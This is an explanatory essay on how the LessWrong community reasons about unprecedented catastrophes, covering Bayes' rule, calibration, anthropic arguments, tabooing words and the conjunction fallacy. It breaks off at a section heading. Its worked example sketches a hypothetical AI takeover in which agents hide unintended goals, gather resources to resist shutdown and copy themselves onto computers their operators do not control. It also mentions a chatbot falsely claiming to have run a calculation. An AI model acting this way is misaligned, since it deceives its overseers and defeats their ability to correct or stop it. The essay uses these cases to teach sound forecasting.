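# How the LessWrong community judges speculative scenarios and arguments about far-future risk

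## LessWrong and the problem of judging catastrophes that have not happened

LessWrong is an online forum for people who want to reason better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, founded it in 2009, and many of its members think that advanced AI could destroy humanity. To judge that risk, they have to estimate the probability of a disaster when nothing like it has ever happened. Most of the argument concerns existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Over the years, members have assembled methods for stating scenarios, assigning them probabilities, comparing them with past cases, arguing about them and scoring the forecasts afterwards, though they disagree about most of these methods.

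LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others started in 2006 to write about getting one's beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky had written about 700 posts there by 2009. Readers call these essays the Sequences, and members still use their vocabulary. In the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* (2023), Ruben Bloom, the site's lead administrator at the time, warns newcomers that other members will expect them to know the main ideas, much as people at a mathematics conference assume calculus. The ideas are less original than their tone suggests. In 2014 Yudkowsky estimated that 60 percent of the material was standard, another 25 percent could be found elsewhere with a hard search, and 15 percent was new.

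Around 2013, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction and LessWrong's other leading contributor, Scott Alexander, moved to his own blog, according to the EA Forum, a neighbouring site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. By 2015, activity on LessWrong was a fraction of its peak. In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016), Anna Salamon argued for reviving the site because, without one place where people reliably read and answer each other, arguments turn into a string of non sequiturs. A member called Vaniver took charge and, according to LessWrong's *Rationalist Movement*, authorised Oliver Habryka to form a team. Habryka's team relaunched the site on new software in 2017. Full-time developers were now running the forum for the first time, and according to LessWrong's own brief history (2019), activity recovered and held steady.

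In a footnote to the guide, Bloom says that one of Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" for founding the site was to help people think about AI by teaching them to reason better, at a time when few took the idea of dangerous AI seriously. Members who wanted to improve the world as much as they could found the case for worrying about AI convincing early on, and the people who now run the site do so mainly because they want powerful AI to turn out well. One reader complained in a comment on the guide that a newcomer who had just read that LessWrong was about rationality would open the front page and find mostly AI. Because Yudkowsky taught his methods with this application in mind, the agreement of members who learned to reason from his essays and then came to share his worry is not independent evidence for it, though this does not discredit the methods themselves.

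### Why the usual checks fail

Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but the risk of human extinction can't be estimated this way because it has never happened. Some natural hazards have left partial evidence, such as craters from old asteroid impacts, which geologists can date and measure. But as the philosopher Teruji Thomas notes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), we have little evidence about catastrophes that a hypothetical technology would cause.

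Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, suspected that the lack of past catastrophes also lowers people's estimates of the risk. He drew on research showing that people on flood plains treat the worst flood in recent memory as roughly the worst that can happen. When engineers build dams and levees, the small floods stop, people take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage rises. People who know only wars and epidemics may likewise assume that nothing worse can happen. This is an argument by analogy, and Yudkowsky conceded that there was not yet any experimental work on how people think about existential risks.

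Forecasters of extinction also lack the feedback that weather forecasters get the next day. Nobody who correctly forecasts extinction will be alive to learn it, and someone who gave it a 10 percent chance can live through the whole period without having been wrong. Past disasters are poor practice because knowing the outcome distorts judgement. In a 1995 experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have foreseen a flood at one of its drawbridges. Among those who knew only what the city had known, 76 percent thought the flood too unlikely to call for precautions, but 57 percent of those who also knew that the flood had happened thought the city negligent. The experimenters told a third group to avoid hindsight bias, and 56 percent still thought the city negligent.

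Another problem is that only survivors can count past catastrophes. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that observers would find themselves on a planet that had not yet been destroyed, no matter how often catastrophes struck. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concluded that people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that leave no observers. The usual comparison is to a fishing net with six-inch holes, which would catch no small fish however many there were.

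Thomas thinks the comparison is misleading. In his model, a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and each eruption may end life. Someone born late in the sequence counts the eruptions in the geological record. Life's long survival is evidence that dangerous eruptions are rare. But given that survival, the true eruption rate is probably somewhat higher than the recorded one, because histories with many eruptions tended to end before anyone could count them. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel, so the recorded rate is a fair guide, and that the earlier writers focused too much on the second effect.

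LessWrong members have had a similar argument in the comments on *Anthropically Blind*, a post that rejects the anthropic shadow. One imagined two rounds of Russian roulette with a revolver that holds one bullet and has an unknown number of chambers, and asked whether surviving the first round teaches the player anything, given that only a survivor could use the lesson. Another answered that the player now knows there is more than one chamber. By ordinary probabilistic reasoning, surviving is also evidence for six chambers over two, since the chance of surviving is 5/6 with six and 1/2 with two. Thomas's argument is probably the stronger one for hazards with a long record. It helps little with AI, because AI did not exist during the centuries without an AI catastrophe.

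### Bayes' rule

The roulette calculation uses Bayes' rule, which tells a person how far to change a belief when new evidence comes in. LessWrong members like to express beliefs as credences. A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim; Bloom's example is to say "a 1% chance or lower" where others would say "extremely unlikely". The rule is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 1 percent is the same thing as odds of 1 to 99, and the rule then reads:

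posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby note in their entry on odds for the site's wiki that odds are convenient because people only need to know this ratio, not how probable the observation was overall.

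Suppose someone gives a disaster scenario a credence of 1 percent, then sees evidence that is ten times as probable if the scenario is true as if it is false. The odds move from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of 10/(10 + 99), or about 9 percent. A second, independent observation of the same strength would bring the odds to 100:99 and the credence to just over 50 percent.

A medical example in the Alignment Forum's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* shows why the answer often surprises people. Of 100 students, 20 are sick. A test comes out positive for 90 percent of the sick and 30 percent of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:4 by 3 gives 3:4, so a student who tests positive has a 43 percent chance of being sick. Counting the students gives the same answer, since 18 sick students and 24 healthy ones test positive, and 18 out of 42 is 43 percent.

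The prior and the likelihood ratio in the medical case come from counts of students, but there are no such counts for an unprecedented catastrophe. Both numbers must come from judgement, and Bayes' rule only keeps those judgements consistent with each other. Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and still reach very different probabilities. If one starts at 1 percent and the other at 1 in 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 10 moves them to about 9 percent and 0.1 percent.

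The rule can also be used to measure the feedback problem. If one model of the coming century gives extinction a 10 percent chance and another gives it a 0.1 percent chance, humanity's survival would favour the optimistic model by a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. Someone who began undecided between the two would end the century only about 53 percent confident in the optimistic one.

### Conservation of expected evidence

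Yudkowsky drew a further constraint from the same mathematics in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Write H for a hypothesis, E for a possible observation, and P(H|E) for the credence in H after seeing E. Then:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

A person's credence in a hypothesis today must equal the average of the credences they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how probable each outcome is. If seeing a piece of evidence would raise their credence, failing to see it must lower it.

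For example, suppose the scenario has a credence of 1 percent, and the observation has a 50 percent chance of appearing if the scenario is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is again 10, and the overall chance of the observation is 5.45 percent. If it appears, the credence rises to about 9.2 percent; if it does not, the credence falls to about 0.53 percent. The fall is small because it is the likely outcome, and the average of the two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 1 percent.

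The rule forbids reasoning in which every outcome confirms the theory. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. In those trials, a bad life proved the accused woman's guilt, but so did a good one, because witches were supposed to pretend to be virtuous. Arguments about AI can make the same mistake. Someone may treat deceptive behaviour in a safety test as a sign of danger, and then treat honest behaviour as a sign of danger too, because a clever deceiver would hide. If deceptive behaviour would be evidence of danger, honest behaviour cannot be, though it may be only very weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system would probably have behaved honestly too.

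Conservation of expected evidence allows people to predict which way their minds will probably change. People often overstate it as a ban on such predictions. The advice at the end of LessWrong's wiki entry on the principle reflects this mistake, since it tells anyone who can anticipate an update in a particular direction to make it now. Abram Demski corrected the mistake in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019). A person who is nearly sure of a universal law should expect to become slightly surer with each new case. A small chance of finding a counterexample, which would make their confidence collapse, balances the likely small gain.

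Joe Carlsmith applied the corrected version to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Suppose you are 80 percent sure that a future model, which he called GPT-6, will be frighteningly capable. Your credence in an AI catastrophe would be 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it is not. Your credence today should then be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 percent. When you find out, it has an 80 percent chance of rising by 8 points and a 20 percent chance of falling by 32.

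To be consistent, a person can give at most a 50 percent chance that one of their credences will ever double, and at most a 10 percent chance that it will grow tenfold. A sceptic who puts the risk of doom at 1 percent, but sees a 50 percent chance that the next few models will persuade them to raise it to 5 percent, is inconsistent. Someone 99.99 percent sure of doom must likewise put the chance of ever dropping to 99 percent at no more than 1 in 100.

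Carlsmith had found this kind of error in his own estimates. In an earlier report he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant systems by then at 65 percent. Together those figures implied that, if the systems were built, he would be about 92 percent confident that humanity would avoid catastrophe. He expected to feel much less calm than that, and decided the 5 percent was too low. The arithmetic did not settle whether to revise the estimate or distrust the feeling. He could have decided that his future fear would be excessive, as a nervous flyer might, but he trusted it because he judged that his future self would know more.

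### Calibration

Consistent credences can still be wrong, so members also care about calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of many claims a 70 percent probability, about 70 percent of them turn out to be true.

Most people who feel sure are wrong more often than they expect. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter describes an experiment in which Alpert and Raiffa asked people factual questions and had them give ranges they were 98 percent confident contained the answers. About 20 of the 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In a second experiment, the researchers scored people, explained calibration to them at length and tested them again. The share of answers outside the ranges fell from 34 percent to 19 percent, still far above 2 percent. Experts did no better in the cases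 he cites. Seven internationally known engineers estimated the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, each giving a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of being right. None of the ranges contained the actual height.

Yudkowsky included himself among the overconfident. He had once given a 90 percent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and by 2006 he called that statement "complete gibberish". He also warned that people who learn about overconfidence tend to notice it in their opponents, which makes them slower to change their own minds than before.

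Calibration is hard to check for existential risk because it requires many resolved questions. Testing whether someone's 1-in-1,000 forecasts come true once in a thousand times takes thousands of forecasts. A good record on elections or benchmark scores shows that a person can handle uncertainty in those fields, but relying on that record for a single unprecedented event means assuming that the skill carries over.

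### Rules, guidelines and habits

The norms LessWrong members describe vary in force. Moderators enforce a few rules, such as the ban on fake accounts that vote for their owner, with penalties from a warning to expulsion. Individual members have written guidelines for good argument, including *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* and *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*. Bloom links to both but notes that they are not official. The remaining norms are habits, such as giving credences, offering bets and saying "oops" in public. Many members also open posts with an "epistemic status", a note on how confident the author is and why. Demski puts one at the top of the essay on conservation of expected evidence and another after each of its six main sections, ranging from "confidence at the level of mathematical reasoning" to low confidence.

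The boundaries are not firm, especially for newcomers. Moderators read each new member's first post or comment before it appears and look for, among other things, a grasp of the ideas in the Sequences. A beginner's first post may be rejected for neglecting a habit that an established member can ignore.

Members disagree about the guide. One critic thought its advice on first posts implied that people must write a bachelor's thesis before they may take part, while a commenter on the draft, which Bloom had posted for feedback, thought demanding requirements were on balance a good filter. Bloom was planning a separate list of discourse norms at the time and admitted being much less certain what it should look like. Several readers wanted the guide to say plainly that members fall short of its standards, and one said they do so more often than not. Another disliked a sentence about what "the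 community believes", arguing that deferring to a community is not a way to arrive at true beliefs. Readers also objected to the guide's definition of rationality, which ties it to good decisions and to winning. One asked whether a person who felt certain of winning the lottery, bought a ticket and then won had been rational.

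## Stating a scenario so that it can be checked

Someone who writes that "AI will destroy us" hasn't said which systems would do it, how, or when. Bayes' rule doesn't help evaluate such a claim, because nobody can work out how probable an observation would be if the claim were true. LessWrong members therefore try to restate a scenario before arguing about it, so that some possible observation would count for or against it.

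### Expected observations and tabooed words

Yudkowsky's *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007) starts with the puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says it does, because the air vibrates, and another says it doesn't, because no brain hears anything. Yet both would expect a sound recorder left beside the tree to play back the same crash. Nothing that might happen would settle their argument by surprising one of them and not the other. Yudkowsky advises asking of any belief what one expects to see because of it and, better still, what one expects not to see.

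People can still hold beliefs about things they can't observe directly. Someone who knows the strength of gravity can predict that a bowling ball dropped from a 120-metre building will crash about five seconds later. Alchemists who thought a substance called phlogiston caused fire made no such predictions, and fitted the explanation to each fire after seeing it.

The next step is to replace disputed words with descriptions of what they stand for. LessWrong members call this "tabooing" a word, after a party game in which players must describe a word without saying it. In *Taboo Your Words* (2008), Yudkowsky applies this to two people who disagree about whether a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound. Without the word "sound", one says that the tree makes the air vibrate and the other says that it causes no experience of hearing, and these claims don't contradict each other. Tabooing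 can also expose a hidden disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that if you asked a group of futurists whether artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes and think they agreed. If they had to describe what they expected to see without words like "computers" or "think", they might find that they expected quite different things.

Replacing a word with a synonym doesn't count. According to LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo*, philosophers have a similar procedure, called "unpacking", with the same requirement. The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks the site's own work suffers from loaded names. In *Danger of suggestive terminology*, he revives an old complaint about programmers who label a piece of code "understand" or "goal" and then read too much into the label. A scenario in which an AI system "wants" power has the same weakness until someone describes how that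 system would behave differently from one that doesn't want power.

### Two lists of norms

The remaining steps are to separate observation from inference and to say how confident one is. The fullest advice on them is in Duncan Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023), a list of ten guidelines. Five of them bear on stating a scenario:

- Keep your inferences apart from your observations.
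- Give your rough level of confidence.
- Make claims clear and falsifiable, or admit that you haven't.
- Hold at least two hypotheses that fit the evidence.
- Don't exploit the vagueness of categories.

Sabien illustrates most of the guidelines with a careless sentence and better versions of it. He replaces "Keto works" with a report that the speaker lost eight pounds, including what they ate, for how long, and how they checked that they were in ketosis. A listener can then accept the weight loss and still doubt that the diet caused it. On confidence, he describes a group that agreed there was "a very real chance" of some outcome. When interviewed later, one member said they had meant 20 percent and another said 80.

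A credence still doesn't show what it is based on. Two people may both say 10 percent, one after a year of study and the other after an afternoon, and the second should expect the next good argument to change their estimate more. A writer can explain the basis for a credence in an epistemic status. One of Sabien's examples works like a short epistemic status. An investor admits to having only a hunch, but adds that they have put in half of last month's pay and that their last hunch this strong returned 300 percent. One past success is weak evidence, but the investor has told the listener what kind of claim it is, which is all Sabien asks of people who can't make their claims falsifiable.

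To explain why people should keep more than one hypothesis, Sabien imagines a bag of 70 red and 30 green marbles. The best single guess for the next ten draws is ten reds, but the chance of drawing ten reds is under 3 percent. Similarly, the most probable storyline for the next twenty years can still be very improbable, and people can plan around it without believing it.

Rob Bensinger, another member, liked the list but disagreed about what the basics were, and soon published his own, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). The two lists overlap a good deal. Bensinger's "reducibility" covers concrete language and tabooing, "probabilism" covers numbers, and "experience-owning" includes flagging inferences as inferences. Under "alternative-minding", he tells people to ask what evidence they have that a rival hypothesis is false. This is closer to asking for a likelihood ratio than Sabien's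 advice to keep two hypotheses in mind. Under "reality-minding", he also wants people to run worthwhile tests and to reward those who bet or record predictions in advance. This is a useful addition because a testable claim can go untested for years.

Bensinger named his principles with nouns partly because he didn't want to give orders. He suspected that conversations would go better if people said a comment lacked experience-owning than if they told its author to own their experience.

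Sabien's list had already provoked an argument over whether it sounded like orders. One member compared it to a sign put up without asking in a shared garden. The member said newcomers would think they had to obey it, and would have preferred a sign that began "I personally think". Sabien replied that he had considered the title "Duncan's Basics" but rejected it because a softer title would have misrepresented his confidence. He thought the list was much closer to an objectively correct description of good discussion than to one user's opinion. He also expected that any attempt to write it jointly would end in endless vetoes. The objector answered that newcomers had no reason to assume, without evidence, that Sabien was more likely to be right than they were.

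The objector has a point about the evidence. Sabien drew up his list by naming thirteen people he considered unusually good communicators, including Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon, and writing down what they did more often than others. The list describes a style he admires, but it doesn't show that adopting the style leads to more accurate conclusions. Bensinger's list is no better supported, and a later reviewer complained that many of its items came without justification. The case for the steps that matter here rests mostly on the arithmetic of probability, since someone who can't name an observation that would be more probable under one hypothesis than under another has no way to update.

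### A worked example

Suppose the person who said "AI will destroy us" is willing to answer questions. After some tabooing, the claim might look like this:

| Part | Restated claim |
| --- | --- |
| Actor | Software agents that companies have trained to run long projects with little supervision |
| Mechanism | Training leaves the agents with goals that nobody intended. They hide this, gain enough computers and money to resist a shutdown, and then act against the people who could stop them |
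| Outcome | They kill nearly everyone, or take control in a way that people can never reverse |
| Date | By the end of 2045 |
| Credence | 10 percent |
| Epistemic status | "I have read the main arguments on both sides but have no inside knowledge, and one good counterargument could halve my number" |

The speaker should also separate what they observed from what they inferred when giving evidence. For example, they may say that chatbots already lie because a chatbot told them it had run a calculation when it hadn't. They observed the false statement, but they are inferring that the chatbot meant to mislead them. It may instead have produced the kind of sentence people write after finishing a calculation, with no further aim.

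The table still lacks early signs, which matter most for a catastrophe because nobody will be around to score the final prediction. The speaker first suggests that AI will become much more capable by 2030. That prediction could fail, but it doesn't help test the scenario, because people who expect AI to go well make it too. A better sign would be that, by the end of 2030, an agent in ordinary commercial use copies itself to computers its operator doesn't control and conceals the copy. Say the speaker gives this a 60 percent chance if the scenario is true and 30 percent if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing the sign would move the odds from 1:9 to 2:9 and the credence from 10 to about 18 percent. If 2030 passes without it, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.7, and the credence falls to about 6 percent.

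All these numbers are judgements, and another person might reject every one. But the two people can now argue about whether 30 percent is too low, which is better than arguing about whether AI will destroy us.

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less probable, but people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Someone who gives 10 percent to a detailed scenario in which humanity loses control of AI by 2045 should give more than 10 percent to the broad claim that humanity loses control of AI by then. If the detailed scenario fails, they should lower their probability for the broad claim, but not to zero. They should say beforehand how much they would lower it. Otherwise, they can fall back on the broad claim whenever a detailed scenario fails.

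### Why this scenario?

A clear scenario may still not deserve anyone's time. In *Privileging the Hypothesis* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines police with no clues to a murder in a town of a million people. A detective suggests they consider Mortimer Snodgrass, since he could have done it. The suggestion does harm even though it isn't an accusation. Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy, and of the three people named, only Mortimer has brown hair. When a witness reports a brown-haired person leaving the scene, the police think they have solved the case and forget everyone else in town with brown hair.

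Most of the evidence needed to find the right answer goes into finding the few possibilities worth discussing. Yudkowsky measures this evidence in bits, where one bit is an observation with a likelihood ratio of 2. If one of a billion boxes holds a diamond, it takes about 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes. Another 4 bits multiply the odds on the right box by 16, from 1:9 to 16:9, which is a probability of 64 percent.

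Anyone who raises an AI catastrophe should be able to say why they chose that scenario over others. The more specific the scenario, the more evidence they need. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky treats the idea that AI will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit proposition, and says people who start by asking about it lack the first 98 bits of evidence. The idea that people will lose control of machines more capable than themselves covers many more possible futures, so it needs far less evidence, but it still needs some. So does the idea that all will be well. Someone who argues that advanced AI will probably be harmless because nobody knows what it will do has also picked one outcome without giving evidence for it.

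The *Matrix* question is an example of what Yudkowsky calls generalising from fictional evidence. He had used the term in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. He wrote that when he tried to introduce people to the subject of advanced AI, their first response more than half the time was to bring up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They treated the plot as something that had once happened on a planet much like Earth and might happen again, though they didn't take the films as prophecy.

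A storyteller must choose one course of events, however uncertain the future is. Yudkowsky parodied the alternative with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 percent. Storytellers also need an exciting plot, and Nick Bostrom has pointed out that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, because it would be no fun to watch. People who start from films end up asking who would win a war against robots, when there may be no war. Even serious forecasters run a similar risk when they write a forecast as a story, and *AI 2027* is an example.

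Yudkowsky once caught himself making the mistake. Someone had said that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel wasn't very powerful, and Yudkowsky was replying that the character had lost most of his hardware when he realised he was citing facts about someone who didn't exist.

The evidence that films distort forecasts is indirect. In his chapter on cognitive biases, Yudkowsky relies on an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Yudkowsky reasoned that a whole film must have a larger effect than a glimpse of an irrelevant number, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

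### Biases that exaggerate or hide a risk

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. Participants judged that accidents kill as many people as disease, although disease kills about 16 times as many, and they thought homicide was a more common cause of death than diabetes or stomach cancer. Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths that two newspapers reported. People's errors correlated with the newspapers' selective coverage, at 0.85 for one newspaper and 0.89 for the other.

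The availability heuristic could bias estimates of AI risk in either direction. People may underestimate the risk because nobody remembers a human extinction. But someone who reads about AI catastrophe on LessWrong every day has plenty of vivid but imaginary examples in mind, and may overestimate it.

Another shortcut is to reject whatever sounds absurd. This usually works, because most strange claims are false. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky describes three situations where it fails. People may know a law that overrides appearances, as when physics predicts that a helium balloon will rise. They may have abstract evidence, such as statistics, and ignore it because the result sounds silly. Or the world may be changing so much that familiarity is a poor guide, which he thinks is true of any forecast fifty years ahead. In 1913 Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for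 telling investors that the human voice could soon be sent across the Atlantic, which his accusers called absurd. Yudkowsky concludes that over the past few centuries people would have predicted better by saying "I don't know" than by ruling out whatever sounded absurd.

One commenter objected to counting only the absurd-sounding things that had happened and not the many that hadn't, and recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half had come close. Another replied with an example in which a sceptic gives ten absurd-sounding claims a 1 percent chance each, and one of them comes true. Compared with someone who gave each claim 10 percent, the sceptic gains a factor of 1.1 on each of the nine false claims, or about 2.4 in total, but loses a factor of 10 on the true one. Both commenters seem right. Absurdity is a reason to give a claim a lower probability, but rarely a reason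 to put it near zero without looking at the argument.

It is hard to know when a scenario that seems absurd deserves a closer look. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022), Scott Alexander worried about becoming like the man who rejects evolution because monkeys obviously can't turn into humans. He also called relying on other people to correct him a coward's way out.

Scope neglect affects how much people care about a risk. Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds, varying only the number of birds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The most widely accepted explanation is that they pictured one exhausted bird soaked in oil and chose an amount based on how that image made them feel. People respond similarly when human lives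 are at risk. When Carson and Mitchell raised the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold, the amount people would pay to remove the risk rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

If concern barely grows with the number of victims, people will care far too little about extinction relative to its size. Yudkowsky also noticed that people who would never hurt a child sometimes respond to talk of extinction by saying perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. He admitted this evidence was only anecdotal.

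Experts can also dismiss real dangers too quickly. When Leo Szilard proposed that a chain reaction could be used to make nuclear weapons, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to be worth investigating.

### Accusing other people of bias

There are so many known biases that anyone can find one in an argument they dislike. A believer in AI catastrophe can accuse a sceptic of the absurdity heuristic, and the sceptic can accuse the believer of being influenced by films. Yudkowsky extended his warning about overconfidence to biases in general. He cited experiments in which Taber and Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. Students put more effort into attacking arguments they disagreed with, and a balanced set of arguments made their views more extreme. Those who knew most about politics were more prone to these errors,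 because they had more knowledge to use against opposing arguments. Yudkowsky told his readers that he might have harmed them by teaching them another bias to accuse people of.

His remedy is to deal with the facts first. Anyone who wants to know the yearly chance of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the record of past impacts, because calling a novel about a strike apocalyptic and naive doesn't help to estimate that chance. Accusing someone of the conjunction fallacy is more useful than saying only that believers enjoy apocalyptic stories, because the critic will naturally list the details that make the scenario improbable, and the two can then discuss and check them.

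### Can doom scenarios be falsified?

Some critics think that the most confident believers in AI catastrophe fail the site's own test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares that they considered the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom. They wrote that one would expect a book with that title to be full of evidence, but they didn't find it. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer, but that doesn't refute their objection. When the essay appeared on the EA Forum, a commenter responded that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated critics who would accept only empirical evidence, but this doesn't answer the objection either.

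A LessWrong member had made the objection more precisely, about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The member said that MIRI's researchers were more than 99 percent sure of doom because of a deep theory of intelligence, yet avoided unusual predictions about what would happen before then. The member argued that a theory that good should yield sharp predictions about earlier events. Likewise, if someone predicted an asteroid strike, people would want to know where in the sky to look before society moved into bunkers.

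Another member answered with a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. Those who say the fire will kill the dog also predict that the room will get hotter and brighter. This prediction distinguishes them from people who expect the fire to go out, but not from people who expect the fire to grow and the dog somehow to survive. The latter can't point to a distinguishing prediction either. The member argued that believers in AI catastrophe had been right in their dispute with people who thought human-level AI was impossible in their lifetimes. Their dispute with optimists who also expected powerful AI agents was not yet settled, but people could still compare the two views by examining their assumptions and asking which was simpler.

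Under Bayes' rule, when two views give an observation the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation shouldn't change anyone's credence. This answers the charge that the doom scenario is meaningless, but it doesn't support 99 percent confidence in it. If nothing observed so far favours the scenario over its optimistic rivals, that confidence has to come from the arguments alone, and the calibration experiments showed that people who feel that sure are often wrong. The objection is much weaker against someone who says 5 or 10 percent. According to a third member of the same discussion, most people who want to slow AI down claim only "at least 5%", or that nobody knows.

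Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such numbers with those of John Graunt, who used London parish records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone could repeat his calculation, which isn't possible with the figures the institute quotes for AI doom, such as Yudkowsky's 95 to 100 percent. But people can check the shorter-term forecasts attached to such a figure, like the 2030 sign in the worked example, if they know what was predicted beforehand. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's book conceded that it would be fair to criticise an argument that had predicted obviously sociopathic behaviour from every AI system the size of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. People who made no prediction about such systems avoid that criticism, but they can't claim credit when one misbehaves.

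## Splitting a scenario into steps and multiplying the probabilities

Several things would have to happen for AI to take over the world, and an obvious way to estimate the chance of a takeover is to estimate the probability of each and multiply. LessWrong members disagree about how far to trust the result, because people tend to find a detailed story more probable than it can be, but can also get a number that is far too small when they split the story into steps and multiply.

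### Why details make a story convincing

Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 undergraduates a short description of Linda, a 31-year-old woman who was single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable, and 89 percent of them put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". They had committed the conjunction fallacy, because the probability that two claims are both true can't exceed the probability that either one is true. Yudkowsky explains in his chapter on cognitive biases that a sample of a thousand women would contain more bank tellers than feminist bank tellers.

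The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version that couldn't be misread this way. They offered students a bet on 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student picked a sequence and would win $25 if it turned up. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the front. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent picked the longer sequence, although it can't turn up without the shorter one. From any given starting roll, the shorter sequence has a 0.82 percent chance and the longer one 0.55 percent. The students seem to have judged by resemblance, since the die is mostly green and the longer sequence has a larger share of green.

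Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At the Second International Congress on Forecasting, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities. The invasion makes the suspension easier to believe because it provides a reason for it, but the first forecast already includes a suspension for that reason or any other.

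Details can also affect what people will pay. Johnson and colleagues asked business students who were about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, students offered more for policies that covered less: $17.19 for the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip.

Adding details to an AI scenario quickly makes it less probable. If five added details each have an 80 percent chance given everything before them, the full scenario is only about a third as probable as the version without them. The same applies to reassuring scenarios. Yudkowsky warns against arguing that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E when the failure of any one of them could kill everyone.

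People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10 percent chance, at least one will happen 52 percent of the time, but people guess lower. They make the opposite error when all the events must happen, guessing too high for seven independent events with a 90 percent chance each, which have only a 48 percent chance of all happening. Extinction in the next century could come from any of several causes, so someone can overestimate the probability of every particular story of how it happens and still underestimate the total risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the US government was making a practical version of this mistake by guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" attacks with resources that emergency services could have used in any disaster.

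### The chain rule

The correct way to combine steps is the chain rule, which for three steps reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The second factor is the probability of B if A has happened, and the third is the probability of C if both have. This equation holds for any three events and extends to any number of steps. People get wrong answers from it when they put in the wrong numbers or include steps that the outcome doesn't need.

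### Nate Silver's six stages

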